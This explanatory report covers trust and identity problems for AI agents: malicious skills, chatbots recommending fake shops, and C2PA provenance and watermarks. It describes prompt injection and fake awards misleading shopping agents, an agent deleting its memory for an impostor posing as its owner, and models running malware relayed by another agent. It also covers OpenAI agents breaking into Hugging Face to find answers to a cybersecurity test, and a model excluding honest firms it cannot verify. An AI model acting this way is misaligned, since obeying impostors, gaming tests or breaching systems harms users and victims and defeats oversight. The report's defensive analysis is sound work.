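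A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. If an agent had followed ClawHavoc's instructions inside a sandbox, it could have lost only the passwords stored there. A user who pasted the command into her own Terminal would have bypassed the sandbox. Marketplaces can also use sandboxes to test skills before people install them, though attackers can design skills to stay inactive until the test ends. Liu and colleagues ran each skill for at most 60 seconds and describe their 157 cases as a lower limit, partly because some attacks stayed dormant.

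An ordinary network sandbox would have done little to stop postmark-mcp, because a mail tool has to reach the mail service and the blind copies went out as part of the same emails. A narrower permission, allowing mail only to recipients the user had approved, would have worked better. The mail service, or a filter outside the tool, could have enforced it and rejected the extra address without anybody having to recognise the tool as malicious. The drawback is that the user has to approve each new correspondent.

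A skill's author can use one field to list tools that the agent may use without asking, but this doesn't restrict the agent to those tools. Of the 6,061 skills in which Pandey and colleagues could read this part of the file, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. The field also can't express access to passwords. Limits have to come from the agent's software or the operating system, where the skill's author can't change them.

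### What marketplaces ask of publishers

During ClawHavoc, ClawHub required a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill. In March, Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub and SkillsDirectory identified publishers by their GitHub login. Skills.sh had no login for publishers and added a skill to its index when somebody downloaded it with the site's command-line tool. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* found no marketplace that tied publication to a verified identity.

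ClawHub has since added more checks, though accounts differ on whether they happen before publication. Koc and colleagues say each skill first goes through scans, an automated verdict and a summary card. Pandey and colleagues found no mandatory review before publication in ClawHub's documentation. Koc and colleagues have inside knowledge of the system, but their collection of public skills includes the 206 that it had judged malicious, which suggests that a bad verdict didn't always keep a skill out. Signing was still only a proposal on 31 May. Xu's OpenAgenet would go further, with its root accepting and signing records for skills and tool servers as well as agents.

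Checking publishers' legal identities would have made ClawHavoc's accounts harder to replace. It probably wouldn't have deterred the developer of postmark-mcp, who already used his own name. It would also burden hobbyists and people with good reasons to publish anonymously. Marketplaces could instead reserve a company's name for whoever controls its web domain. The developer could then have published his mail tool, but not as postmark-mcp. This rule wouldn't have stopped the auto-updater skills, which didn't use a company's name.

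## Fake shops and false credentials that AI systems believe

A skill marketplace can reserve a company's name for whoever controls the company's web domain. Nobody can reserve names this way on the open web, where anyone can register an address containing a brand's name and copy the brand's logo, photographs and prices. Shoppers have had to watch for these fake shops for years, and in 2026 researchers found AI assistants recommending them.

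### Cloned shops in ChatGPT's answers

The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026. The retailer Next took it over, and Russell & Bromley no longer had its own website. In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's answers about the brand included links to cloned shops. According to TechSpot, the clones accepted orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. They advertised discounts of up to 80% and used addresses such as therussellbromleyofficial.

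Ask Silver also found clones of Dunelm, a home furnishings retailer, in ChatGPT's shopping results. Dunelm still has an official website, so the lack of one can't fully explain why clones appear there.

Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that scammers might have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT. Landymore, in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*, takes this to mean that they slipped malicious pages into its training data. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT found the clones by searching the web. This fits better with OpenAI's response, which was to remove the sites from its search index. Landymore also describes a BBC journalist who wrote a blog post calling himself a champion hot dog eater, after which ChatGPT told other users that he was one.

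### Podqi's test of three assistants

In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The questions included which websites were best for buying a brand and whether it shipped internationally (Landymore, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, 2026). Each assistant gave 2,265 answers, or 15 per brand, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026).

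| Assistant | Answers with a risky site | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% | 340 |
| ChatGPT | 8% | 181 |
| Gemini | 4% | 91 |
| All three | 9% | 612 |

Podqi counted an answer whenever a risky site appeared in it, even if the assistant warned against the site. In 57% of these cases the assistant recommended the site as a place to shop, in 34% it listed the site without comment, and in 9% it gave a warning. About one answer in 20 therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its cases. The rounded figures imply that Perplexity and Gemini together warned users in about 3% of theirs.

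"Risky" covers more than working fake shops. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) explains that Podqi also counted old brand domains registered by somebody else and dead sites that anyone could buy, along with shops that imitate a brand or sell copies. Of the 4,437 domains in the study, Podqi classed 351 as suspected fakes and 367 as dead. A dead site can't take a shopper's money unless a scammer registers the address. The 9% figure therefore overstates how often an assistant named a shop that could have defrauded a shopper at the time.

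CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* gives a much higher figure, with more than 18% of answers drawing on a fake, infringing or invalid website. Podqi tested the assistants in two rounds, but timing doesn't explain the difference, because Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, gives 12% for the first round and 7% for the second. Podqi considered 16% of domains risky, so the figure doesn't come from that share either.

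The words "drew on" may explain the difference. An assistant can consult a page without naming it in the answer, so a count of everything consulted would be higher than a count of the sites shown. CBS News gives no breakdown that would confirm this. The 9% figure is safer to use because it agrees with the separate results for the three assistants.

Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about regional websites and international delivery, at 16%. Answers about large brands contained them about half as often as answers about small brands. Asked about the streetwear brand Stüssy, Perplexity named us-stussy.com, a fake shop, as the official website and "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items". The real address is stussy.com. Assistants also listed regional shops for brands that had none. Fake pages probably get into answers more easily when there is little genuine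 material about a shop for a search to find.

Podqi sells brands protection against counterfeits and impostors, so it benefits when brands worry about chatbots. One of the brands in the test, Madhappy, is its client. Podqi also wrote the questions, so the results don't measure how often real shoppers get such answers or how many lose money. Google pointed out that Gemini links to its sources so that users can check them. Perplexity's spokesperson said Perplexity was "consistently" the most accurate AI in research tests but didn't explain the Stüssy answer.

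A test by another company, Searchable, suggests that the problem extends beyond Podqi's questions. In July, Searchable published the results of more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. According to Infobae, about one in 15 answers that contained web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. Perplexity again had the highest rate, at 10%, while Gemini had 5% and ChatGPT 4%.

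### From invented addresses to planted ones

Chatbots also give wrong web addresses when no scammer has misled them. In 2025, the security firm Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family for the websites of 50 brands. *Holiday Shopping on ChatGPT Raises Scam Concerns* (Captain, 2025) reports that 33 of the 97 domains in the answers didn't belong to the brand. Five belonged to unrelated companies, and the other 28 were unregistered or inactive. Netcraft identified none of them as an active phishing site, which imitates another site to steal passwords or card details.

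Netcraft later asked AI search tools about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks. This time some answers contained malicious material, and the proportion varied by tool, according to *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*. Checking whether an address exists can keep a model from recommending one it has made up, but it doesn't help against a cloned site, because that address is real.

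A scammer may not need a convincing website to get into an AI system's answer. Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* describes an attack that researchers ran in a sandbox, without posting anything publicly. They tested the full attack only on three open-source research agents. For commercial tools, they measured how often each tool cited text written by ordinary users. Such text made up about 12% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and far less in OpenAI's equivalent. These figures indicate the tools' exposure to planted comments, but not how often such comments would mislead them.

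### Sellers with invented awards

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested AI systems that could also pay. In a simulated market, customer agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and bought from them. Some sellers tried to attract orders by claiming awards they had never won, inventing satisfied customers or falsely warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection.

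None of the tactics affected Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the strongest injections. GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the dishonest sellers when injection was used. The two smaller models also paid more to sellers who used fake awards or fake popularity. GPT-4o was a widely used commercial model, so small size can't fully explain the failures. The experiment compared finished models, so it couldn't isolate which part of their training made the difference.

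Resisting prompt injection and recognizing a false award are different skills. A restaurant has no legitimate reason to give instructions to a customer's agent, so a model can learn to ignore any instructions it finds in a menu. But some restaurants do win awards, so an agent that ignored every mention of one would lose useful information. If it believed them all, it would be easy to fool. False statements about stock misled shopping agents in Louck and colleagues' tests for a similar reason.

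The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues found that answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A bad seller could exploit this without lying, and proof of the seller's identity wouldn't prevent it.

### Tests of newer models

Those models are now old, but newer ones still buy fakes. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) sent nine AI models on 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight averaged about 42%.

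A model can also avoid a fake by refusing to recommend anything it can't confirm. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed an invented company beside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Two recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company.

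This caution harms honest newcomers. A real company that opened last month may have left no more trace online than an invented one, and a model that excludes companies it cannot verify will exclude both. The loss could be considerable, since ConsumerAffairs also reports a study of 11,573 AI answers in which 85% of recommendations went to brands outside the top five in their industry. If a small honest shop could prove who it was, a cautious model would have less reason to leave it out.

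### An impostor who poses as the owner

An agent can be wrong about its owner as well as about a shop. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up agents on OpenClaw with email, chat accounts, files and the ability to run commands on a computer. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers worked with the agents and tried to mislead them.

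One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with the owner, it noticed that the account's ID was different and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, and the agent accepted them as its owner. It followed their orders to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access.

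The agent used the same model both times, so a difference in training can't explain why it resisted once and gave in once. The account ID could have exposed the impostor in the new channel too, but nothing forced the agent to check it. The study describes selected incidents and doesn't measure how often such deception works, so it can't be used to rank the models.

### When the request comes from another agent

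Models can also place too much trust in messages from other agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would run malicious software on the computer they were working on, both when asked directly and when another agent passed on the same request. In the first version of the paper, seven of 17 models complied with the direct request, and 14 complied when it came from another agent.

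A revised version, with 18 models, had different results. All 18 obeyed the other agent, but 17 also gave in to the direct attack. Only one model refused a person but obeyed an agent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. The effect still matters for design, because a system of agents may be only as secure as the agent that is easiest to fool. An attacker who can't fool the agent that holds the passwords can try to fool the one that sends it tasks.

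A plausible explanation is that developers train models to be wary of harmful requests from users and of instructions on web pages, but a message from another agent in the same system looks like an ordinary step in a job that somebody has already approved. Software does the same damage whoever asked for it, so an agent should refuse a request from another agent if it would refuse the same request from a user.

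### Why a claim of identity is only text

The cloned shop, the restaurant with the fake award, the false owner and the compromised colleague all exploit the same weakness that a malicious skill does. The model reads "official site" or "I am your owner" as text and can judge whether it sounds plausible, but an impostor can copy plausible words.

Chat software labels text by how it arrived, for example as a user's message or a search result. The label doesn't show who wrote the text, so whoever wrote a page in the search results can claim to be anyone. If an agent asks a suspicious shop to confirm its identity, the reply comes from the same shop and could also be false.

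People have this problem on the phone, so banks advise customers to hang up and call the number on their card. An agent also needs a second channel that the other party can't write to. Its software could look up an account ID, fetch a list from a brand's own domain or check a signature. The result has to reach the agent separately from the page or message, because a fraudster can add the words "verified merchant" to a page.

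The value of any sign of honesty depends on how much harder it is for a fake shop to display. Suppose that a share *h* of honest shops and a share *k* of fake ones display the sign. Seeing it multiplies the odds that the shop is honest by

*h* / *k*.

In an invented example, nine of every ten shops that a search finds are honest, so the odds start at 9 to 1:

| What the assistant finds | Honest shops | Fake shops | Chance that the shop is honest |
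|---|---|---|---|
| The words "official site" | 60% | 95% | 85% |
| A credential from a careful issuer | 60% | 1% | 99.8% |
| A credential from a lax issuer | 60% | 30% | 95% |
| No credential from the careful issuer | 40% | 99% | 78% |

The words "official site" should make the assistant slightly more suspicious, since fake shops use them more often. A shop with a credential from a careful issuer is almost certainly honest. A missing credential is only weak evidence of a fake as long as many honest shops lack one. In the example, 78% of the shops without the credential are honest, so an assistant that rejected them all would lose a large part of the market.

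### Checking a shop against the brand's own domain

For cloned shops, the simplest proof is a list that the brand publishes at its own address:

1. The brand lists its regional websites and the sellers it has authorised.
2. When a shopper asks about the brand, the assistant's software fetches the list over an encrypted connection.
3. It compares the exact domain of every link in the search results with the list.
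4. It removes or marks the links that don't match before the model writes its answer.

If Stüssy published such a list, us-stussy.com would fail the check. A similar list from Converse would exclude converseshop.us.com, a fake shop that CBS News mentions. A shopper might take the "us" for Converse's American branch, but the brand's real domain is converse.com, and only whoever controls that domain can add an address to its list. Checking for an encrypted connection wouldn't expose the fake shop, since a fraudster can get a certificate for any domain he controls.

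The assistant still has to learn which domain belongs to the brand. This is easy for Lululemon but harder for small labels, for which Podqi found more risky sites. A trademark office or company register could record the domain, which would make it part of the root of trust.

Abandoned domains are harder to handle, because whoever registers a brand's lapsed address can publish a new list there and pass every check. A credential that ties the domain to a named company and expires after a few months would limit the damage. A company that closes a brand's website, as happened with Russell & Bromley, could also keep the old address and use it to name the shops that still sell the goods. ChatGPT could then have checked the clones against that site, if its search had been built to do so.

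### Signed credentials for shops and awards

Many honest shops sell goods from dozens of brands and appear on few of the brands' lists. For these shops, a bank or payment company could sign a credential stating that a domain and a public key belong to a particular registered business. A brand could add a signed statement that this business is an authorised seller. The two statements should be separate, because a second-hand shop can be honest without the brand's approval.

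The same method works for awards. If an awards body signed a statement for each winner, a customer's agent could check restaurants' claims and ignore any that were unsigned. This would have exposed the invented awards in Microsoft's market, if the agent's software did the checking. It wouldn't have helped against the warnings about food poisoning, because a restaurant can't easily hold a certificate that refutes every rumour a competitor might invent.

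Shopping assistants would also have to use the credentials. An assistant that earns a fee from sales might recommend a shop that pays a higher fee over one with better credentials. The burden would be greater for small sellers than for chains, especially if each assistant required a credential from a different issuer.

### A separate channel for the owner

The false owner on Discord is easier to stop, because an agent normally has few owners and can learn who they are in advance. During setup, the owner links an account ID or public key to the agent. The software around the model then accepts dangerous commands, such as deleting memory or changing administrators, only from that account or with that key's signature. Other people's messages still reach the model, but they can't trigger those commands, however persuasive they are.

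With such a rule, the display name wouldn't have mattered in either channel. The rule would fail if a thief took over the owner's real account, so the most dangerous commands should also need confirmation on a second device. An owner who lost both the account and the device could be locked out of her own agent, so she would need a way to recover access. Recovery is a weak point because anyone who can reset the owner's key can take control of the agent, and an impostor may find it easier to fool a support desk than to steal the account and the device.

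Agents that take requests from other agents need a similar check. A narrow delegation grant can provide one, even if the sender has been hijacked. For example, if the grant covers only fare searches, the receiving agent's software can reject a request to install a program without relying on the model to judge whether the sender seems trustworthy.

### The honestly registered bad shop

A fraudster can also register a real company, buy a domain that doesn't imitate another company's, and obtain a valid credential in his own name. His shop then sends counterfeits or nothing. He passes every identity check because he has told the truth about who he is. A payment mandate only limits how much each customer can lose.

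Identity is more useful after the first complaints, when banks and assistants can connect them to a company and the issuer can revoke its credential. How much this deters the scammer depends on the cost of starting again, as with fake accounts on Moltbook. If a new company and credential cost $200 and each victim pays $80, he profits from the third victim onwards, so even quick revocation may come too late.

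Having the payment company hold the money until delivery would work better, because a shop that sent nothing would earn nothing, whatever name it used. Honest shops would have to wait to be paid, which would be hardest on small ones. A shop that sent convincing counterfeits would still get the money unless the buyer noticed in time.

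## Signed records of where content came from

A shop that passes every identity check can still advertise a sofa with an AI-generated photograph. The shopper's agent has confirmed who the seller is but not where the picture came from. News photographs raise the same problem. The best-known answer is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The standard specifies how to attach a signed history, called a Content Credential, to a photograph, video, recording or document. According to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates support it.

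### How a picture gets its record

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. Under the specification that C2PA (2026) published in January, a camera that supports the standard does the following:

1. It writes several statements about the picture, such as the camera's model and the location.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the statements, which ties the record to this file.
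3. It lists the statements in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It stores the whole record inside the image file.

The hash has to skip the part of the file that holds the record, because the camera can't hash a record it hasn't finished.

The photographer then crops the picture, so the camera's hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard leaves the old record alone and adds a second one. In simplified form, the file now contains:

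```
Record 1
  action:   created, captured by a camera
  picture:  hash 8f2c
  signed:   the camera's key

Record 2
  opened:   the picture from record 1 (checked: valid)
  action:   cropped by a person
  picture:  hash c7a9
  signed:   the editing program's key
```

Because signing takes time, C2PA recommends adding a record only at important moments, such as when the photographer exports the finished picture. The program may delete details that could endanger her, such as her location, but it must note the removal. It must not delete the list of edits or the hash.

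AI generators use the same format. In C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a generator records its name, the time and a label showing that a trained model made the picture. If AI changed only part of a file, the record can mark which area of an image or which paragraph of a document it changed. The record can also include the prompt and any reference images.

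Anyone who receives the cropped picture can check it with software called a validator, which:

1. finds the newest record and checks its signature;
2. checks that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a list of trusted issuers;
3. hashes the statements and compares the results with the signed claim;
4. hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the record.

The validator can't repeat the last step for record 1, because the file no longer contains the original picture. C2PA therefore has the editing program check the camera's record when it opens the original and write down the result. The recipient has to trust the program for that step.

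C2PA's root of trust is its list of issuers, which covers cameras and software. A valid signature may show which make of camera signed a picture without naming the photographer. Photographers and newspapers can add their identity with an extension to the standard.

### From the camera to an agent's summary

The record's survival depends on every program that handles the picture:

| Stage | What happens | What is left of the record |
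|---|---|---|
| Camera | Takes and signs the picture | Record 1 |
| Editing program | Crops it | Records 1 and 2 |
| News site with supporting software | Shrinks it for phones | Records 1 and 2, plus a third |
| News site with ordinary software | Shrinks it for phones | Nothing, or a record whose hash doesn't match |
| Screenshot of the news site | Copies what is on the screen | Nothing |
| Agent's summary | Describes the flood in new words | Nothing, unless the agent's software makes a new record |

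*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading files among the things that strip the signed records. Some agents, such as Perplexity's shopping Assistant, work from screenshots, so the record is lost before the model sees the picture. An agent that downloads the original file still needs separate software to check the signature, because the model can't see it in the picture.

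C2PA's remedy for lost records is to keep a copy online that people can find from the picture alone. The publisher can hide a watermark in the picture that points to the copy. It can also compute a fingerprint, which, unlike a hash, stays similar when the picture is shrunk. But a fingerprint match is weaker evidence than a hash match. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that attackers can craft content that matches somebody else's record, so that the content appears to have the history in that record.

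Platforms also have to show the record to their users. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a notice in the description. One video is a small test, and platforms may have improved since then. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, but membership doesn't show how the company handles uploaded files.

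### The camera that signed an AI picture

In 2025, a photographer named Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. He used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines a new shot with a picture already on the memory card, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph. He didn't need to steal a key or break the cryptography, because the camera didn't check that the whole picture had come through the lens before signing it.

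After Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, ran the signed AI image through two C2PA-certified validators. Adobe's reported the signature as valid, the other reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The paper puts the revocation in November 2025 and the Adobe result "over six months later", which can't both be right in a paper dated April 2026, but the error doesn't affect the finding that the validators disagreed.

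C2PA's rules make the revocation check optional to protect privacy. They allow a validator to check a single certificate with its issuer, which reveals to the issuer that someone is examining a file signed with it. They forbid downloading a list of all revoked certificates, even though this would reveal less about what the reader is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues want the check to be compulsory, and revocation seems to achieve little without it.

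They found three other weaknesses:

- **Time.** An outside service can sign a timestamp for the record, but nothing in the signed record refers to that timestamp. An attacker can replace it, and last year's flood may then look like today's.
- **Place.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location outside the part of the file that the hash covers. The researchers changed the location, and a certified validator displayed the false one without a warning.
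- **Age.** An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Expired certificates are part of the reason for such failures. C2PA's specification says that a camera's record would stay valid indefinitely.

Certification doesn't catch all of this. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes C2PA's conformance program as verifying that products follow the specification. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the program relied largely on what companies reported about their own products, without examining their source code. They advise against using the records for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence yet. This advice seems too strict for journalism, where an editor can treat a valid record as one clue among several, but it is sensible for an agent that would accept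 the validator's result without further checks. The Pixel and version 2.3 of the standard include some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining ones.

### What a watermark can and can't detect

A watermark is a signal that a generator hides in its output for a detector to find later. Google's SynthID hides one in the pixels of images and in the choice of words in text. Because the signal is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot or a copy and paste.

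In a simplified version of the text watermark, a function computes a 0 or a 1 for each possible next word from that word, the few words before it and a secret key. The model draws two candidates for the next word and keeps one that has a 1, if either does. When the candidates are different words, at least one has a 1 three times out of four, so watermarked text averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 for ordinary text.

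Suppose the detector reports a watermark in a 100-word text if it counts at least 65 ones. Fewer than 0.2% of ordinary texts would reach that number by chance. To keep false alarms equally rare in a 20-word text, it has to require 17. The chance of detecting the watermark is then:

| Text | Words that still carry the signal | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words, unchanged | 100 | 99% |
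| 100 words, lightly rewritten | 50 | 33% |
| 100 words, heavily rewritten | 25 | 4% |
| 20 words, unchanged | 20 | 23% |

Changing a word also disrupts the signal in the next few words, because the function uses the words before each one. A second model that paraphrases the whole text can remove nearly all of the signal. Some text carries little signal to begin with because the model has few words to choose from. For example, there is only one sensible way to complete "The capital of France is". Google's version repeats the contest several times for each word to get more evidence from a short text, but it has the same weaknesses.

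Even a perfect watermark detector would show only that a generator with a particular key had produced the content. It would not give the author, source or list of edits, which C2PA's records address. Finding no watermark proves little, because the content may have come from another company's model. Marchal and colleagues add that a real photograph with a misleading caption has no watermark, while an honest photograph may have one because somebody used AI to tidy the background.

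The two methods can also contradict each other. A picture could carry both a generator's watermark and a validly signed record that describes it as a person's work. An agent that checked only the signature would accept the picture, while one that checked both could hold it for a human to examine.

### Signed fakes and honest unsigned pictures

A valid record, like any signed statement, can be false or misleading. For example, an attacker can photograph a good print of an AI image, and the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. This works even if the camera has no fault like Nikon's.

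The opposite mistake is to treat a missing record as a sign of forgery. A bystander with an old phone can't sign her picture of a flood, and a newspaper's software may have stripped the record from a signed picture. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has them.

An invented example shows how the two errors trade off. A news agent receives 950 honest pictures and 50 fakes. Of the honest pictures, 100 still have a valid record. At first only one of the fakes does, but then attackers learn how to get 20 of them signed:

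| What the agent accepts | Honest pictures rejected | Fakes accepted | Share of accepted pictures that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| Only signed pictures, one fake signed | 850 | 1 | 1% |
| Only signed pictures, 20 fakes signed | 850 | 20 | 17% |

In the last row, the signed pictures are less trustworthy than the whole pile, and the agent would also have thrown away nearly nine-tenths of the honest pictures. The agent would do better to use a valid record to confirm a particular claim, such as that a picture came from a certain newspaper, and to judge unsigned pictures by other evidence. As with signed web requests, a missing signature would be suspicious only if the newspaper signed everything it published and the file had not passed through software that strips records.

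### When a model paraphrases its sources

C2PA's format has covered plain text documents since version 2.3, and developers have published free software for signing them. One method converts the record into invisible characters within the text, so the record survives copying and pasting. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library that does this, the specification recommends the method only when no other is feasible. A signature on text is as strict as one on a picture, so changing a single word breaks the match.

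A signature covers only the exact text that was signed, which is a problem for agents because they mostly pass on information in their own words. Suppose a newspaper publishes this signed sentence: "Engineers said the Mill Street bridge may close on Friday if the river rises." A news agent then tells a driver's agent, "The Mill Street bridge closes on Friday." The newspaper's signature doesn't cover the new sentence. The news agent can sign it, but that would only prove that the news agent wrote it.

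In their March 2026 paper, Marchal and colleagues propose recording the whole exchange when one agent queries another. A log would store the exact question and the asking agent's credentials and purpose. The reply would include a signature and a summary of how the answering agent produced it, including the sources it used. Signed provenance chains would show who created each piece of content, with what technology and on whose authority. If two agents gave conflicting answers, a third could examine both logs and decide between them.

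For the sentence about the bridge, a useful record would have to be more detailed than a list of sources. It might look like this:

```
source:    newspaper's page, fetched 3 March at 16:20
           hash 7be1, newspaper's signature valid, copy kept
passage:   paragraph 4, sentence 1
output:    "The Mill Street bridge closes on Friday."
relation:  paraphrase
made by:   news agent, version 12, for the driver's agent
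compared:  no
signed:    the news agent's key
```

The record needs a copy of the page because the newspaper may change it, and nobody can recover the old text from a hash. It needs the exact passage so that a checker doesn't have to search the whole article. The "relation" line shows whether the text is a quotation, which software can compare letter by letter, or a paraphrase, which somebody has to read. Anyone who compares the two sentences in this example will see that "may" and the condition about the river have disappeared. Without that comparison, the driver gets the wrong information even though every signature in the chain is valid.

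Small distortions add up when several agents pass on a report. If each paraphrase preserves the meaning 98% of the time, and nobody corrects earlier mistakes, the meaning survives ten paraphrases only about 82% of the time. With a complete chain of signed records, the last agent can go back to the newspaper's sentence instead of relying on the ninth paraphrase.

A chain can also expose false agreement. Marchal and colleagues describe an agent that finds a fictional story about a company's collapse on social media and reports it as news, which other agents then repeat. If each source is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that five independent sources are all wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five reports go back to the same post, the chance is still 10%. An agent that could follow the chains would count one source instead of five.

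The software that fetches pages should write the log, because a model's own account of its work is poor evidence. Marchal and colleagues note that current models can produce a plausible explanation for an answer they had already reached. A log can show that the agent opened the newspaper's page, but not how much the page influenced the answer.

Detailed logs would also reveal what people ask their agents and why. Marchal and colleagues warn that such records could be used for surveillance, and they accept that logging every exchange would be difficult at scale. Agents could keep the full logs private and share only the source and passage.

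Only some of the parts exist so far. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators already produce C2PA records, and working software can sign text. The C2PA guide of July 2026 explains how to record the prompts and reference material used to make an AI image, and an agent's software could presumably list the web pages used for a summary in the same way. The logged exchanges between agents and the third agent that settles disputes are still only proposals.

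### What the labelling laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act both require labels on AI-made content. California's legislature amended its law in October 2025, postponing the first duties and adding others for platforms and camera makers.

| Law | Who has to act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Companies that supply AI generators | Mark audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as AI-made | August 2026, unless the 2026 amendments set a later date for older generators |
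| EU | Organisations that publish the output | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | August 2026 |
| California | Makers of generators with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer a visible label, and provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large online platforms | Show users the provenance data in a file, and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
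| California | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Offer buyers of new devices the option of recording provenance | 1 January 2028 |

Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the EU's duties would start that August, but the EU amended the Act that summer. The European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, so their makers should check the final text for their deadline.

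Both laws have exceptions that matter for agents. The EU doesn't require publishers to disclose AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. It also exempts generators from marking text when they only help with ordinary editing and don't substantially change what the user supplied. California's marking duty doesn't cover text.

California's rule for platforms is the most likely to keep the flood picture's record intact, because it covers the stage where records are commonly lost. A hidden mark showing that a model wrote the sentence about the bridge would help the driver much less, since she already knows she is talking to an agent. Neither law requires the agent to record which newspaper it read or to keep the word "may".

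## Tracing break-ins by AI agents to their operators

Records of what an agent did also matter when it breaks into someone else's computers. The victim needs to know whose agent it was so the operator can stop it, delete what it took and answer for the damage. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, spent days investigating a break-in by AI agents without knowing they belonged to one of its own customers, OpenAI.

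### How two companies found they had the same case

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it through monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. It thought the attacker might have disabled the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. By then, the company had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

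Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 events from the attack, and it used AI to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials that the intruders had touched. Safeguards on commercial models blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours. But the agents had worked from many short-lived sandboxes and through public services, so a network address was likely to lead only to an intermediary.

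On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of the break-in, asking whether its own data had been affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, but at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face.

The link came on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an account the agents had used on an outside storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

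The server name alone would have been weak evidence, because a server that appears in an attack may belong to another victim. The matching credentials were stronger evidence because both companies had found them independently. OpenAI's internal records then linked the storage account to particular tests, and no agent ID was used at any stage of the tracing.

Knowing who operated the models changed how the attack looked. According to Fortune (2026), the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

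### Time to attribution and time to disclosure

Other victims waited much longer to learn of a breach. An AI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until 10 September. Anthropic and Google also disclosed breaches months after they happened. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cases came from misconfigured tests dating back to April.

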